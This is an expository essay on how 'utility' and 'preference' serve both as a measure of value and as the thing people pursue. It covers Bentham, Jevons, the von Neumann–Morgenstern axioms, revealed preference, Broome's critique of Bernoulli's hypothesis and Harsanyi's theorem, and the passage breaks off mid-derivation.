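# Utility and preference as a measure of value and as the thing pursued

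## The two jobs given to preference and utility

A preference is a comparison, such as preferring tea to coffee. Utility is a quantity, and the preferred thing has more of it. Economists, decision theorists and many moral philosophers use both terms in two ways, to name what a person is after when she acts and to measure how good an outcome is. It is easy to switch from one use to the other without noticing.

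When a woman wants an ice cream and buys one from a kiosk, she is pursuing the ice cream. How much good it does her is a quantity she may never think about. An economist who says she "maximized her utility" could mean that, of everything on sale, she got what she wanted most or that she got what was best for her. Usually both are true, so the ambiguity goes unnoticed.

### The terms

An outcome is a way things might turn out as a result of what someone does. In the kiosk case, the object pursued (the state of affairs a person acts to bring about) is that she eats the ice cream, not the ice cream itself, because people want things for what they will do with them. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who wants tea. She has no use for a certificate of ownership for a cup locked in a safe. She wants the state of the world in which she drinks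 the tea.

Whether a person's choices make sense can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Economists often treat outcomes as bundles of goods, such as one ice cream and two oranges. Schwarz gives the example of Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less arbitrarily, and a little later turns down £1 to swap. If outcomes are only mugs, her behaviour makes no sense, because she should have taken the pound if the mugs were worth the same to her, and should not have hesitated in the shop if the red one was worth more. Her choices do make sense if "giving up a mug I already own" also counts as part of an outcome. Schwarz lets utility cover everything that moves a person, including cravings, moral commitments, terror, love and the kind of person she would like to be. But almost any behaviour then fits some set of preferences, and it becomes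 hard to say what would count as acting against them.

A preference is the attitude of ranking one option above another. A person can prefer an option without desiring it. Most people, for example, would rather be hungry than dead but desire neither. Some economists instead use "preference" to mean only the choice a person makes or would make. A utility function assigns numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Representation theorems show which rankings can be numbered this way. A measure of value is a scale that ranks outcomes as better or worse, for one person or for everybody.

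Suppose now that the woman at the kiosk digests milk badly. She prefers ice cream to sorbet and sorbet to nothing, and she will regret the ice cream by evening. With invented numbers, her situation looks like this:

| Outcome | Utility, one numbering | Utility, another numbering | How good it is for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She eats the ice cream | 3 | 100 | 1 |
| She eats the sorbet | 2 | 7 | 3 |
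| She eats nothing | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both numberings are utility functions for the same preferences because both keep her order. The 100 in the second does not mean that she wants the ice cream about fourteen times as much as the sorbet, since 8 would have kept the same order. The last column measures value, and it ranks the ice cream lowest. The definition of a utility function allows this. If milk had agreed with her, all the columns might have had the same order, but the last one would still have recorded a different fact about her.

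### How the word changed its meaning

"Utility" in plain English is usefulness. The philosopher John Broome points out that Australians call a useful vehicle a ute, and in *‘Utility’* (1999) he traces how the technical senses grew out of this ordinary one. Jeremy Bentham was the first to narrow the meaning. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he describes utility as the property by which an object tends to produce pleasure, advantage or happiness, or to prevent pain, for whoever's interest is under consideration. Utility in this sense is a property of the object, such as an ice cream's tendency to do its eater some good.

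Bentham gave the two jobs to pleasure and pain in his first paragraph. He called them our "two sovereign masters", which both show us what we ought to do and determine what we shall do. On the usual reading, though, a person is moved by his own pleasure and pain, while the standard of right and wrong counts the happiness of everyone whose interest is in question, so the measure of value includes more than what motivates each person. Bentham also allowed that people mostly follow his principle without thinking of it, and that some use it more to judge actions, their own included, than to decide on them. But he still wanted the standard to be tied to motives. He wrote that anyone who proposes a rival principle should say what motive a person could have to follow it and, if there is none, what use the principle could be. This is a fair challenge, and it gives perhaps the oldest reason for wanting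 one concept to do both jobs, which is that a measure of value seems useless if it motivates nobody.

William Stanley Jevons brought Bentham's word "utility" into economics in 1871 with *The theory of political economy*, which treats pleasure and pain as the ultimate objects of the science and "to maximise pleasure" as its problem. Jevons quoted Bentham's definition of utility with approval, provided that in economics the "will or inclination" of the person concerned is taken as the sole criterion, for the time, of what is useful. Bentham's definition lets us call ice cream useless to a woman whom it makes ill, but Jevons's proviso rules that out as long as she wants it. The words "for the time" suggest a working rule for studying markets rather than a doctrine about the human good, but the rule still uses what a person wants in place of what benefits them. In his preface, Jevons complained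 that economists had yet to settle "what kind of a quantity utility itself is", and asked his readers to imagine astronomers who could not agree whether Right Ascension, one of the two coordinates that fix a star's position, was a heavenly body, a force or an angle.

Bentham used "utility" to mean a thing's power to do good. After Jevons, economists came to use a person's "utility" to mean, as Broome puts it, her own good. If ice cream does a woman good, her utility in this later sense is the good she gets from it.

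Economists later came to doubt that anyone could measure such a quantity, or needed to. In the early 1900s, Vilfredo Pareto argued that a theory of what people buy requires only the order in which they rank the things on offer. John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on that basis in 1934, and from 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to start from observed choices alone. This school is called ordinalism because only order counts. Textbooks kept utility as an index, the number that marks an option's place in a person's ranking. Utility in this sense can no longer explain why she buys the ice cream, since saying that the ice cream has more utility for her only repeats that she prefers it. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained that the concept was circular: utility is what makes people want to buy goods, and their wanting to buy them shows that the goods have utility.

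The older sense survived alongside the new one. When economists judge policies, they often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of everyone's utilities, *W*(*u*₁, *u*₂, … *u*ₙ), with one *u* for each person. They call the function utilitarian if it is a simple sum, and since utilitarians add up well-being, *u* has to stand for well-being (how well a person's life goes for her). In consumer theory and game theory, *u* stands for the index of preference, and Broome observes in *Lessons from economics* that nothing in those theories requires *u* to stand for anyone's good.

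### The argument that joins them

Few economists would set out the merged picture as an argument. Written out, it has five steps:

1. A person acts on her preferences: of the options open to her, she takes the one she ranks highest.
2. Utility measures preference: one option has more utility for her than another exactly when she prefers it.
3. So whatever she does, she is pursuing utility.
4. Her utility is her good.
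5. So whatever she does, she is pursuing her own good, and anyone who knows her preferences knows what is best for her.

It was once reasonable to treat utility as both the measure of value and the thing pursued. If pleasure is the only thing anyone ultimately pursues and the only thing that makes a life go well, then a single quantity fills both roles, and "utility" is a harmless name for it. Philosophers call the claim about motives psychological hedonism and the claim about value ethical hedonism. Bentham and John Stuart Mill sympathized with both, which is why, in Schwarz's account, they did not properly separate the two conceptions of utility. Both doctrines have long been out of fashion, but the habit of treating utility as one thing has persisted. Without the doctrines, the claim that utility measures value and the claim that people pursue it each need their own argument.

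The first premise is plausible if "preference" covers every motive a person has, but that breadth also makes it less informative. The second step is a definition, so it cannot be refuted, but it leaves open whether the numbers represent anything more than the order of a person's preferences. That question becomes pressing when the options involve risk.

The first two steps show only that the option she takes has the highest number, not that she is pursuing utility (step 3). Broome notes that a person's preferences maximize utility simply by the definition of utility, so step 3, if it means only this, tells us nothing new about her. The number is also not something she could want. If the 3 beside the ice cream were changed to 100, she would have no more reason to buy it, though she would if she were pursuing utility itself. To make step 3 a claim about what people pursue, one has to replace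 the number with something a person could seek, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of her desires. That is a psychological claim, which might be true but needs evidence that the definition cannot supply.

Step 4, which identifies utility with her good, also adds new content to the argument. Broome suggests two reasons why economists accept it. They may think that a person's good consists in the satisfaction of her preferences, so that the ice cream is good for her because she wants it. Or they may think that she forms her preferences by asking what is better for her. Evidence about how people choose bears directly on the second view but hardly at all on the first. Broome holds that economists have made errors by using the word "utility" both for what represents a person's preferences and for her good.

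A case from Schwarz challenges the identification. A soldier knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Since she prefers this outcome, it has the highest utility for her, and by step 4 it is also the best thing that could have happened to her. Some people accept this. A psychological hedonist would more likely deny that the case can occur and insist that the soldier must have wrongly expected to be better off. Schwarz does not try to settle whether rational people are moved only by their own welfare. He asks for data and argument, because the thesis "does not become true through sloppy use of language". That seems right, and it applies equally to rejecting the thesis by definition.

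### Target states and success metrics

*Two Notions of a Goal*, an essay posted on the internet forum LessWrong under the account name paul_dfr, draws a more recent distinction that approaches the same problem from the agent's side. The author is very probably the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx. In a later talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) distinguishes between the signal an agent learns from and the thing it is trying to achieve. He also compares reward to the signals by which we see distance, as the essay does.

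The essay separates two senses of the word "goal". A target state is a state of the world that an agent's actions aim to achieve. A success metric is a magnitude by which the agent represents whether a state is valuable. In the ice cream example, eating the ice cream is the target state, and the success metric is the value conveyed by the biological reward signal that eating it causes. The essay also applies the distinction to artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a number, the reward, after each step and adjusts its behaviour in response. Its target states are whatever its learned behaviour leads it to pursue, and its success metric is the output of the function that computes the reward. The author explained in reply to a reader that "success" here means success from the agent's own point of view, not that of the person who trains it.

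"Target state" is another name for the thing pursued. A success metric, however, is only one kind of measure of value, and it need not measure what is good for the agent. The woman who digests milk badly may get a strong reward signal from her first mouthful of ice cream, even though the ice cream is bad for her. Her case therefore involves the eating she pursues, the strength of her nervous system's reward signal, and how good the eating is for her.

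This distinction also differs from the one between ends and means. Suppose someone reads up on a neighbouring field to help her prove a difficult conjecture. The proof is her end and the reading is a means to it. In the terms of *Two Notions of a Goal*, both are target states, because she is trying to get both done. What measures her progress and how she came to care about the conjecture are separate questions.

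The author claims that economics and philosophy typically present preferences and desires as both success metrics and target states, and that this is arguably why so few people distinguish the two. The claim fits the definitions in economics well. A utility function serves as the metric because it scores outcomes, and economists derive it from a ranking of the states the agent would like to bring about. For philosophy, the author cites only one representative work, which is thin support for a generalization about the whole field. Some philosophers do separate the score from anyone's desires. Schwarz officially uses "utility" for whatever moves the agent, but he mentions that a company board might use the same mathematics with a utility function based on the stipulated goal of raising shareholder value. That function need not match any board member's desires.

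*Two Notions of a Goal* finds nothing formally wrong with letting one function do both jobs. For their purposes, economists can usually take it for granted that people already have preferences. The author, however, worries about explaining how people acquire them. If a score is derived from a person's existing wants, she cannot have acquired those wants by learning from that score. He allows one notable exception among economists, George Stigler and Gary Becker, who in 1977 treated basic utilities as something closer to innate tastes than to learned preferences.

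## Utility as a number that represents preferences

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, those preferences determine a set of numbers that represent both the order of her options and how far apart they are for her. Economists usually mean numbers of this kind when they discuss utility and risk.

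The idea of scoring a gamble by an average is much older. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout, with each prize weighted by its probability. A coin toss that pays $50 or $150 is then worth $100. But most people would rather have a certain $100 than the toss, and that doesn't seem foolish. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction that money brings instead of the money, assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of a person's total wealth. By his formula, the toss is worth about $87 to someone who will own nothing but the payout.

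For Bernoulli, utility is the satisfaction a person gets from money. She gets a certain amount from $100 whether or not she ever compares two gambles, and this satisfaction explains why she turns down the toss. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead began with her comparisons and derived utility numbers from them.

### The four conditions

A lottery, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The person has to rank every lottery that one can make from a given set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Her ranking must satisfy four axioms:

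1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity: if she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some mixture of A and C that she ranks level with B.
4. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A (and otherwise C) to the same chance of B (and otherwise C). The same goes for indifference.

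All of these can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015, revised August 2025) questions completeness with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It is not obvious that a rational person must have a view on which is better. The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone with a glass of water prefers coffee to water, tea to coffee and water to tea. She will swap her water for coffee, then the coffee for tea, and then pay a penny to swap the tea for water, which leaves her with the water she started with and a penny less.

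Continuity looks wrong when one outcome is death. Many people say they would accept no risk to their lives, however small, for $10. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and doing so carries a small risk of death.

Independence has been the most disputed requirement. In the 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices of roughly the following kind. In the first, a person can have $2,400 for certain, or a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she can have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, which by independence should make no difference. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires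 0.34 × *u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utilities can represent both preferences. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, and others that independence is not a requirement of rationality.

If the ranking does satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, and she ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

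EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*O*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*O*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*O*ₙ)

Here *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are the outcomes of the lottery *L*, and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are their probabilities. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. Such a utility function is an expectational utility function.

Most real choices come without stated probabilities. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive the probabilities from preferences too. For example, a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into her omelette does not know the chance that it is rotten. If enough of her preferences among such acts are known, and they satisfy a longer list of axioms, Savage's method gives both a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome.

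### A utility function built by hand

Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Give tea the number 1 and water the number 0. These two choices are arbitrary, like the two fixed points of a thermometer. To place coffee between them, offer her either a cup of coffee or a lottery for tea and water, and vary the odds. With a 95% chance of tea she takes the lottery. With a 20% chance she takes the coffee. By continuity there is a point somewhere between at which she doesn't mind which she gets, and by independence there is only one. For her it is a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. Coffee must therefore have the same number as that lottery:

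*u*(coffee) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

We can use this one measurement to predict rankings that nobody has asked her about. Suppose a faulty machine gives coffee half the time and water the other half. She is indifferent between coffee and a 70% chance of tea, so by independence we can replace the coffee with that chance. The machine is then equivalent to a 35% chance of tea, and its utility is 0.35. She should therefore prefer a 40% chance of tea to the machine. If she does not, either her tastes have changed or her preferences violate one of the axioms.

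Many sets of numbers can represent the same ranking, but preferences among lotteries rule out most of them. For the woman at the kiosk, (3, 2, 1) and (100, 7, 0) both represent her ranking of ice cream, sorbet and nothing, but they conflict as expectational utilities. The first set places sorbet halfway between nothing and ice cream, and the second places it 7% of the way up. If she is indifferent between sorbet and an even chance of ice cream or nothing, only the first set fits her preferences.

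Some freedom remains. We can multiply every number by the same positive amount and add a constant without changing how any two lotteries compare. Multiplying by 50 and adding 20 gives the second scale here:

| Option | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 20 to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 70 |
| Coffee | 0.7 | 55 |
| The faulty machine | 0.35 | 37.5 |
| Water | 0 | 20 |

Both scales put the drinks in the same order and keep the same relative gaps between them. The gap from water to coffee is 0.7 on the first scale and 35 on the second, and the gap from coffee to tea is 0.3 and 15, so the ratio is seven to three on both. The zero point differs, so a utility of 0 for water does not mean that water is worthless to her. The ratio of one utility to another also differs. Coffee has 70% of tea's utility on the first scale and about 79% on the second.

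These numbers also give no basis for comparing people, so they can't settle on their own whether she or her brother should get the last tea bag. He may rank every drink and every lottery exactly as she does, with the same 70%, even though tea delights him and she merely finds it the least bad of the three.

The 0.7 reflects partly how much she likes coffee and partly a convention. If we square the expected utility of every lottery on the first scale, the squares represent exactly the same preferences, because squaring numbers between 0 and 1 keeps their order. Coffee now scores 0.49, roughly midway between water and tea. The only property lost is that a lottery's score is the average of its prizes' scores. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers are the only ones, up to rescaling, that represent her preferences and score lotteries by averaging, but her preferences don't show that these numbers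 give the true size of the differences in how much she likes the drinks. The draft paper *realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two such representations are different ways of saying the same thing. Whether the averaging scale also measures how much good the drinks do her is a further question.

### What "she maximizes utility" means

If utility records only the order of a person's preferences, then anyone who chooses what she most prefers maximizes utility by definition. Schwarz extends this point to gambles in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. When utility is constructed in von Neumann's way, an agent who always takes an option she most prefers thereby maximizes expected utility. This is true of both a miser and a nurse who gives away half her pay, provided that their preferences are consistent. Saying that someone maximizes utility still implies that her preferences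 are consistent, which is false of people who choose in Allais's pattern.

The advice to maximize expected utility is ambiguous. Buchak distinguishes "given your utility function, maximize its expectation" from "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Someone could fail to follow the first only if she had a utility function that did not depend on her preferences being consistent, as Bernoulli supposed everyone did. The second requires only consistent preferences and is equivalent to satisfying the axioms, so someone can follow it without having heard of utility.

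Still, people can easily start treating the number as a cause. *Consequentialism and Preference Formation in Economics and Game Theory* (2017) says that students who first meet expected utility tend to take it as a theory that explains preferences for lotteries by preferences for outcomes. They calculate the utility of a coin toss for $100 or $0 by adding half the utility of each, and this seems to explain why someone wants to bet.

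Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed this mistake among common fallacies in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). They called it a fallacy to say that a person prefers one lottery to another because its expected utility is higher. Her preferences among lotteries come first, and the theorist chooses the utility function to fit them. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the causal utility fallacy. He defines utility from choice, so for him one option has more utility than another because she chooses it.

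The fallacy may be so attractive because it resembles a true explanation. The woman may well have turned down the faulty machine because she likes coffee only moderately and thought a 50% chance of getting it was too low. Her liking for coffee and her view of the odds can both cause her to act as she does. If "utility" meant how strongly she wants each drink, then "she turned it down because it had less utility" would be an ordinary causal claim, and possibly a correct one. Luce and Raiffa object to treating a number as a cause after defining it by the preference it is supposed to explain.

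Buchak divides the disagreement into two questions. The first is whether a person's preferences define her utilities or only reveal them. The second is whether utilities correspond to anything psychologically real. A functionalist, for instance, holds that utility is partly constituted by its role in preference but is still real. Even a thoroughgoing realist, though, has no reason to call utility a goal, because a woman who wants tea desires the tea and not the strength of her desire for it.

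### Whether preference is choice or a state of mind

If we derive utility from preference, what utility measures depends on what preference is. Economists in Samuelson's tradition take preference to be the choices a person makes or would make. In the usual account, as Schwarz describes it in *Objects of revealed preference*, a utility function represents a person's dispositions to choose if they meet certain formal conditions, and economists then assume that this function shows how much she values the goods. That assumption goes beyond the facts used to construct the function, which are only about what she would choose.

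*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is a much-discussed defence of this approach. As the philosopher Johanna Thoma understands the position in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), it now rests on the variety of ways in which people choose, and no longer on a general suspicion of mental states. People choose out of habit, after long deliberation, on impulse or from a sense of duty. An economist who identifies preference with choice can use one theory for all of these choices without knowing how each was made. Researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs a good deal from ours.

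The rival view is that preferences are states of mind that cause choices. Thoma's main example is the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. On this definition, a person prefers one option to another if she ranks it higher after considering everything she thinks is relevant. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists take to be real although nobody observes them directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists also think that preference explains choice and is not identical with it.

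The completeness axiom is almost automatically satisfied if preference is choice, because a person who faces two options will end up with one of them. But it is a demanding condition if preference is a judgement, since she may never have compared the two.

One objection to the behavioural view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the woman takes coffee because she wrongly believes that the tea has run out, her choice does not show that she prefers coffee, and nobody can tell this without knowing what she believes. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must therefore describe a person's options as she sees them, so that this woman chose coffee from a menu without tea. To that extent they have to talk about her mind, but Thoma argues that they can still hold that her preference among those options is simply what she chooses.

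Outcomes that no one person can choose are a harder case. A voter chooses only her own vote, not the winner, but to predict that vote we need to know which candidate she would rather see win. A defender of the behavioural view can appeal to what she would choose if the decision were hers alone, but this hypothetical choice looks very much like a report of her attitude.

Another objection is that if "she prefers tea" means that she chooses tea, it cannot explain why she chose it. Joan Robinson made the same complaint about utility. One reply to this objection comes from the economist Ian Little, who wrote in 1949 that the terrain of England "really is explained by" a map, even though the map is made only from that terrain. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, develops a similar reply, in which a theory explains by bringing many separate facts under one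 pattern. We did something similar when we predicted what the woman would think of the faulty machine. Such explanations are valuable but limited, because they don't tell someone who asks why she drinks tea what appeals to her about it.

Supporters of the mental view claim that they can answer this question, but Thoma disputes their claim with an example from her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning because she prefers its taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. As with Emily's two mugs, her choices are consistent only if the theorist describes the options in more detail, such as coffee on a day with a meeting, when the tea in the house is decent, she isn't about to use up the last bag, and so on. The preferences in the theory are preferences among these detailed options. Her flatmate would instead explain her choices by saying that she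 likes the taste of coffee and wants to keep her nerves down, which are attitudes to much simpler things.

Thoma concludes that treating the detailed preferences as mental states adds nothing to the explanation. One might object that Thoma must have weighed the taste against the nerves, and that the result of this weighing is the detailed preference the theory describes. She replies that we have no reason to suppose the weighing produces a further mental state, since it may simply produce the choice. This reply is persuasive for a cup of tea. It is less persuasive when someone spends a month comparing two job offers, decides that one is better all things considered, and only later signs the contract, because that person has a preference for some time before acting on it.

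Whichever side is right, Thoma's aims in the example are distinct from her ranking of the options. She is after steady nerves and the taste of coffee. The ranking, and any utility function made from it, records which option she prefers when these aims conflict.

Utility also has different uses on the two readings. On the behavioural reading, utility measures a pattern in a person's choices. It can explain a choice by showing how it fits the pattern, but it can guide her only by showing her that her choices are inconsistent. On the mental reading, utility measures how strongly she favours one outcome relative to others. It can then be part of a causal explanation of her choices, and the advice to maximize expected utility becomes advice about how to pursue what she wants when she is unsure what will happen. The mental reading is more ambitious but needs more support. If utility is strength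 of desire, one can ask why a rational person should maximize its expected value rather than, say, give extra weight to the worst outcome.

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mental reading of utility is preferable for describing how people decide, while the behavioural reading is indispensable for saying how they ought to decide. Part of the reason may be that someone who only wants to recommend consistency can argue for the axioms one by one, without first establishing that any quantity in the mind should be averaged. Some researchers hope to identify such a quantity in the brain, but Fumagalli (2013), in *The futile search for true utility*, doubts that economists should base their theory on it.

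### Guiding, assessing and explaining

Okasha's proposal assigns different readings of utility to different purposes. José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2009 book that this will not rescue decision theory. He held that the theory has to guide people's decisions, assess whether those decisions were rational, and explain and predict what people do. Buchak (2009), in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of the book, sets out Bermúdez's argument that no reading of utility suits more than one of these three roles.

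Suppose first that utility only measures preference and that choice reveals preference. This theory offers a person some guidance, because she can use it to make her preferences consistent. But when she faces a new kind of choice, it gives an assessor little basis for judging what she picks, since whatever she picks counts as what she prefers. It also cannot explain her choice, because her preference is inferred from that choice, which was Robinson's objection.

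One repair is to count only considered preferences, those on which a person's choices and statements agree. A man who says he prefers fruit but always takes cake has no considered preference between them yet, and he has to decide whether to stand by his words or his deeds. To decide rationally, he would need a considered preference about which to stand by, and if his words and deeds conflict there too, he faces the same problem again.

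The remaining possibility is for utility to measure how good the outcomes really are. An assessor can then criticize any choice, however new. But Bermúdez argues that a person cannot deliberate with this scale, because she has access to what is good only through her own beliefs. For the same reason, the facts about what is good do not explain her behaviour. If utility instead measures what she believes to be good, the scale is subjective again and has the same problems as before.

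Bermúdez finds a similar conflict over how to describe outcomes. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people imagined a disease that threatened 600 lives. They tended to prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters described the same two options by the number of deaths, people tended to prefer the gamble to 400 certain deaths. To predict these choices, we have to treat "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes, but to assess them, we should presumably treat the two as one outcome and criticize the switch.

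Okasha suggests using different versions of decision theory for different jobs. Bermúdez denies that this is possible, because he thinks the theory's three roles of guidance, assessment and explanation depend on each other. He argues that we ought to make our preferences consistent only because we deliberate with them, so a theory that cannot guide deliberation has no authority to assess it. He gives a related argument to connect guidance with explanation, and concludes that decision theory cannot properly fill any of the three roles.

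Buchak replies that Bermúdez's two arguments undermine each other. If a theory could play one role only to the extent that it could play the others, a version that failed at assessment would also fail at guidance. But Bermúdez describes versions that succeed at guidance and fail at assessment. One of the arguments must therefore be rejected, and she suspects it is the one that ties the roles together. We assess people partly on things they could not have settled by applying the theory, such as whether they overlooked an option or described their problem badly. Alternatively, we could weaken the idea of assessment and judge people only by what they do with the information they have. Some versions that can guide people could then also be used to assess them, though not to criticize them for describing the problem badly.

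Her reply refutes the claim that decision theory is useless, but it leaves the conflict between the roles largely unresolved. Suppose the woman at the kiosk does not know that milk makes her ill. If utility measures how good the outcomes are for her, the sorbet has more utility and she chose wrongly. If utility represents what she wants, given what she believes, the ice cream has more and she chose well. The first verdict depends on a fact she could not have used at the kiosk, and only the second helps to explain why she chose the ice cream.

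## Utility as a measure of a person's good

Suppose the woman at the kiosk learns which foods agree with her, and from then on always prefers whichever of two things is better for her. Her utility then ranks outcomes by how good they are for her. Many economists have also assumed that her expectational utility measures how much better one outcome is for her than another. Broome argues that they had no good reason to assume this and that the word "utility" probably misled them.

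### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The train of thought that Broome describes in *Lessons from economics* has four steps:

1. By definition, the expectational utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.
2. So a person is neutral about risk to her utility. She is indifferent between a gamble and any certain outcome whose utility equals the gamble's average.
3. A person's utility is her good.
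4. So risk to her good is neutral too. A gamble is exactly as good for her as getting its average amount of good for certain.

Steps 1 and 2 only spell out a definition. Step 3 uses "utility" in the other sense, so step 4 is a substantive claim about her life. That claim requires her utility *u* to be a rescaling of her well-being *w*, so that *u* = *aw* + *b* with *a* positive. It isn't enough for the two to put things in the same order.

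The claim is not very plausible. If a person's day is good in proportion to the hours she spends thinking about philosophy, step 4 implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. Broome thinks the certain hour may well be better, because risk to a person's good could itself be bad for her.

Broome calls step 4 Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, although no ambiguous word misled Bernoulli, who wrote in Latin about *emolumentum*. A translator rendered this as "utility" in 1954, but Broome prefers "benefit". Bernoulli saw that a sensible person need not be neutral about risk to her money. He did not draw the closely related conclusion that she need not be neutral about risk to her good either, and apparently nobody else did for two centuries. The hypothesis was so unattractive that by the early twentieth century it had damaged the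 reputation of expected utility among economists.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction does not need the hypothesis. They did not make this clear, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that we could replace their scale with its square and describe the same behaviour by saying that a person maximizes the expected value of the square root of her utility. Their scale is more convenient, and Arrow thought it useful for predicting behaviour, but he saw no ethical significance in it. Using it to choose between social policies, especially policies that involve no risk, would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" govern the distribution of income.

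John Harsanyi, the economist who did most to defend the opposite view, relied at one point on the word "utility" itself. In 1975 he wrote that von Neumann and Morgenstern's function is a utility function, "as its name shows", and that its main task is to indicate how much subjective importance a person gives to her various goals. Broome answers that the name does not show this, either in plain English or under economists' official definition. Broome's explanation of what economists came to believe rests largely on this one passage, and he offers it only as the most likely one. Even if that explanation is wrong, anyone who accepts step 4 needs an argument for it that does not depend on the word.

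Broome first objected to this usage in "Utility", published in *Economics and Philosophy* in 1991. He proposes to stop using the word for a person's good, since "good", "well-being" and "benefit" already serve that purpose. The economist Amartya Sen commented in the next issue, in *Utility: Ideas and Terminology*. Broome's response, *A Reply to Sen* (1991), cites only Bentham, Mill and an earlier essay by Sen on utilitarianism. The titles and references suggest that they disagreed about both what utilitarians had meant by the word and what economists should do with it. In 1999 Sen still listed pleasure, the fulfilment of desire and a representation of choice as things that utilitarians have called utility.

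### An example with square roots

Suppose we have a measure of well-being that doesn't depend on preferences between gambles, and a woman's expectational utility is the square root of her well-being on that measure. Each further unit of well-being then adds less to her utility than the one before. She can choose either 36 units for certain or an even chance of 100 or 0. The certain 36 has a utility of 6. The gamble has a utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so she prefers the 36, even though the gamble would give her 50 on average. She would be indifferent between the gamble and a certain 25. She knows how good each outcome is, but she doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing.

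Suppose there are two people like her, and no risk is involved. One policy gives each of them 36. A second policy gives one of them 100 and the other 0.

| | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 36 for certain | 36 | 6 |
| Even chance of 100 or 0 | 50 (average) | 5 (average) |
| Two people at 36 each | 72 (total) | 12 (total) |
| One person at 100, one at 0 | 100 (total) | 10 (total) |

An economist who wants to rank policies by total well-being but adds up expectational utilities instead will favour the equal policy by 12 to 10, even though the unequal policy produces more total well-being, 100 to 72. His mistake is about the relative sizes of the gaps between levels of well-being. He counts the step from 0 to 36 as 6 and the step from 36 to 100 as only 4, when the gains in well-being are 36 and 64.

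Arrow's objection applies here. If both people stopped being averse to risk, so that their utility rose in proportion to their well-being, the same method would favour the unequal policy, although neither policy would have become better or worse for anyone. Squaring the utility scale, as Arrow does, recovers the well-being figures in this case.

The equal policy may still be right, and many people would choose it out of concern for the person who gets nothing. But that is a judgement about equality. The economist made no such judgement; he mistook an aversion to risk for a fact about how much good each person would get.

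### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had a much better argument for treating utility as a measure of a person's good than the one from its name. Pareto's followers had turned many economists against measuring social welfare as a sum of utilities, and Abram Bergson then proposed replacing the sum with a function of any form, chosen according to one's own ethical values. Harsanyi brought the sum back in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He also filled a gap in utilitarianism. Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for utilitarianism but took it for granted that one should add up people's well-being, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) observe in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

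Harsanyi stated his premises in terms of preference. Broome restates them in terms of what is better:

1. For each person, the ranking of prospects as better or worse for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects as better or worse overall satisfies them too.
3. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

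If all three hold, we can choose an expectational utility function for each person so that the sum of these functions represents overall goodness:

*v*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)

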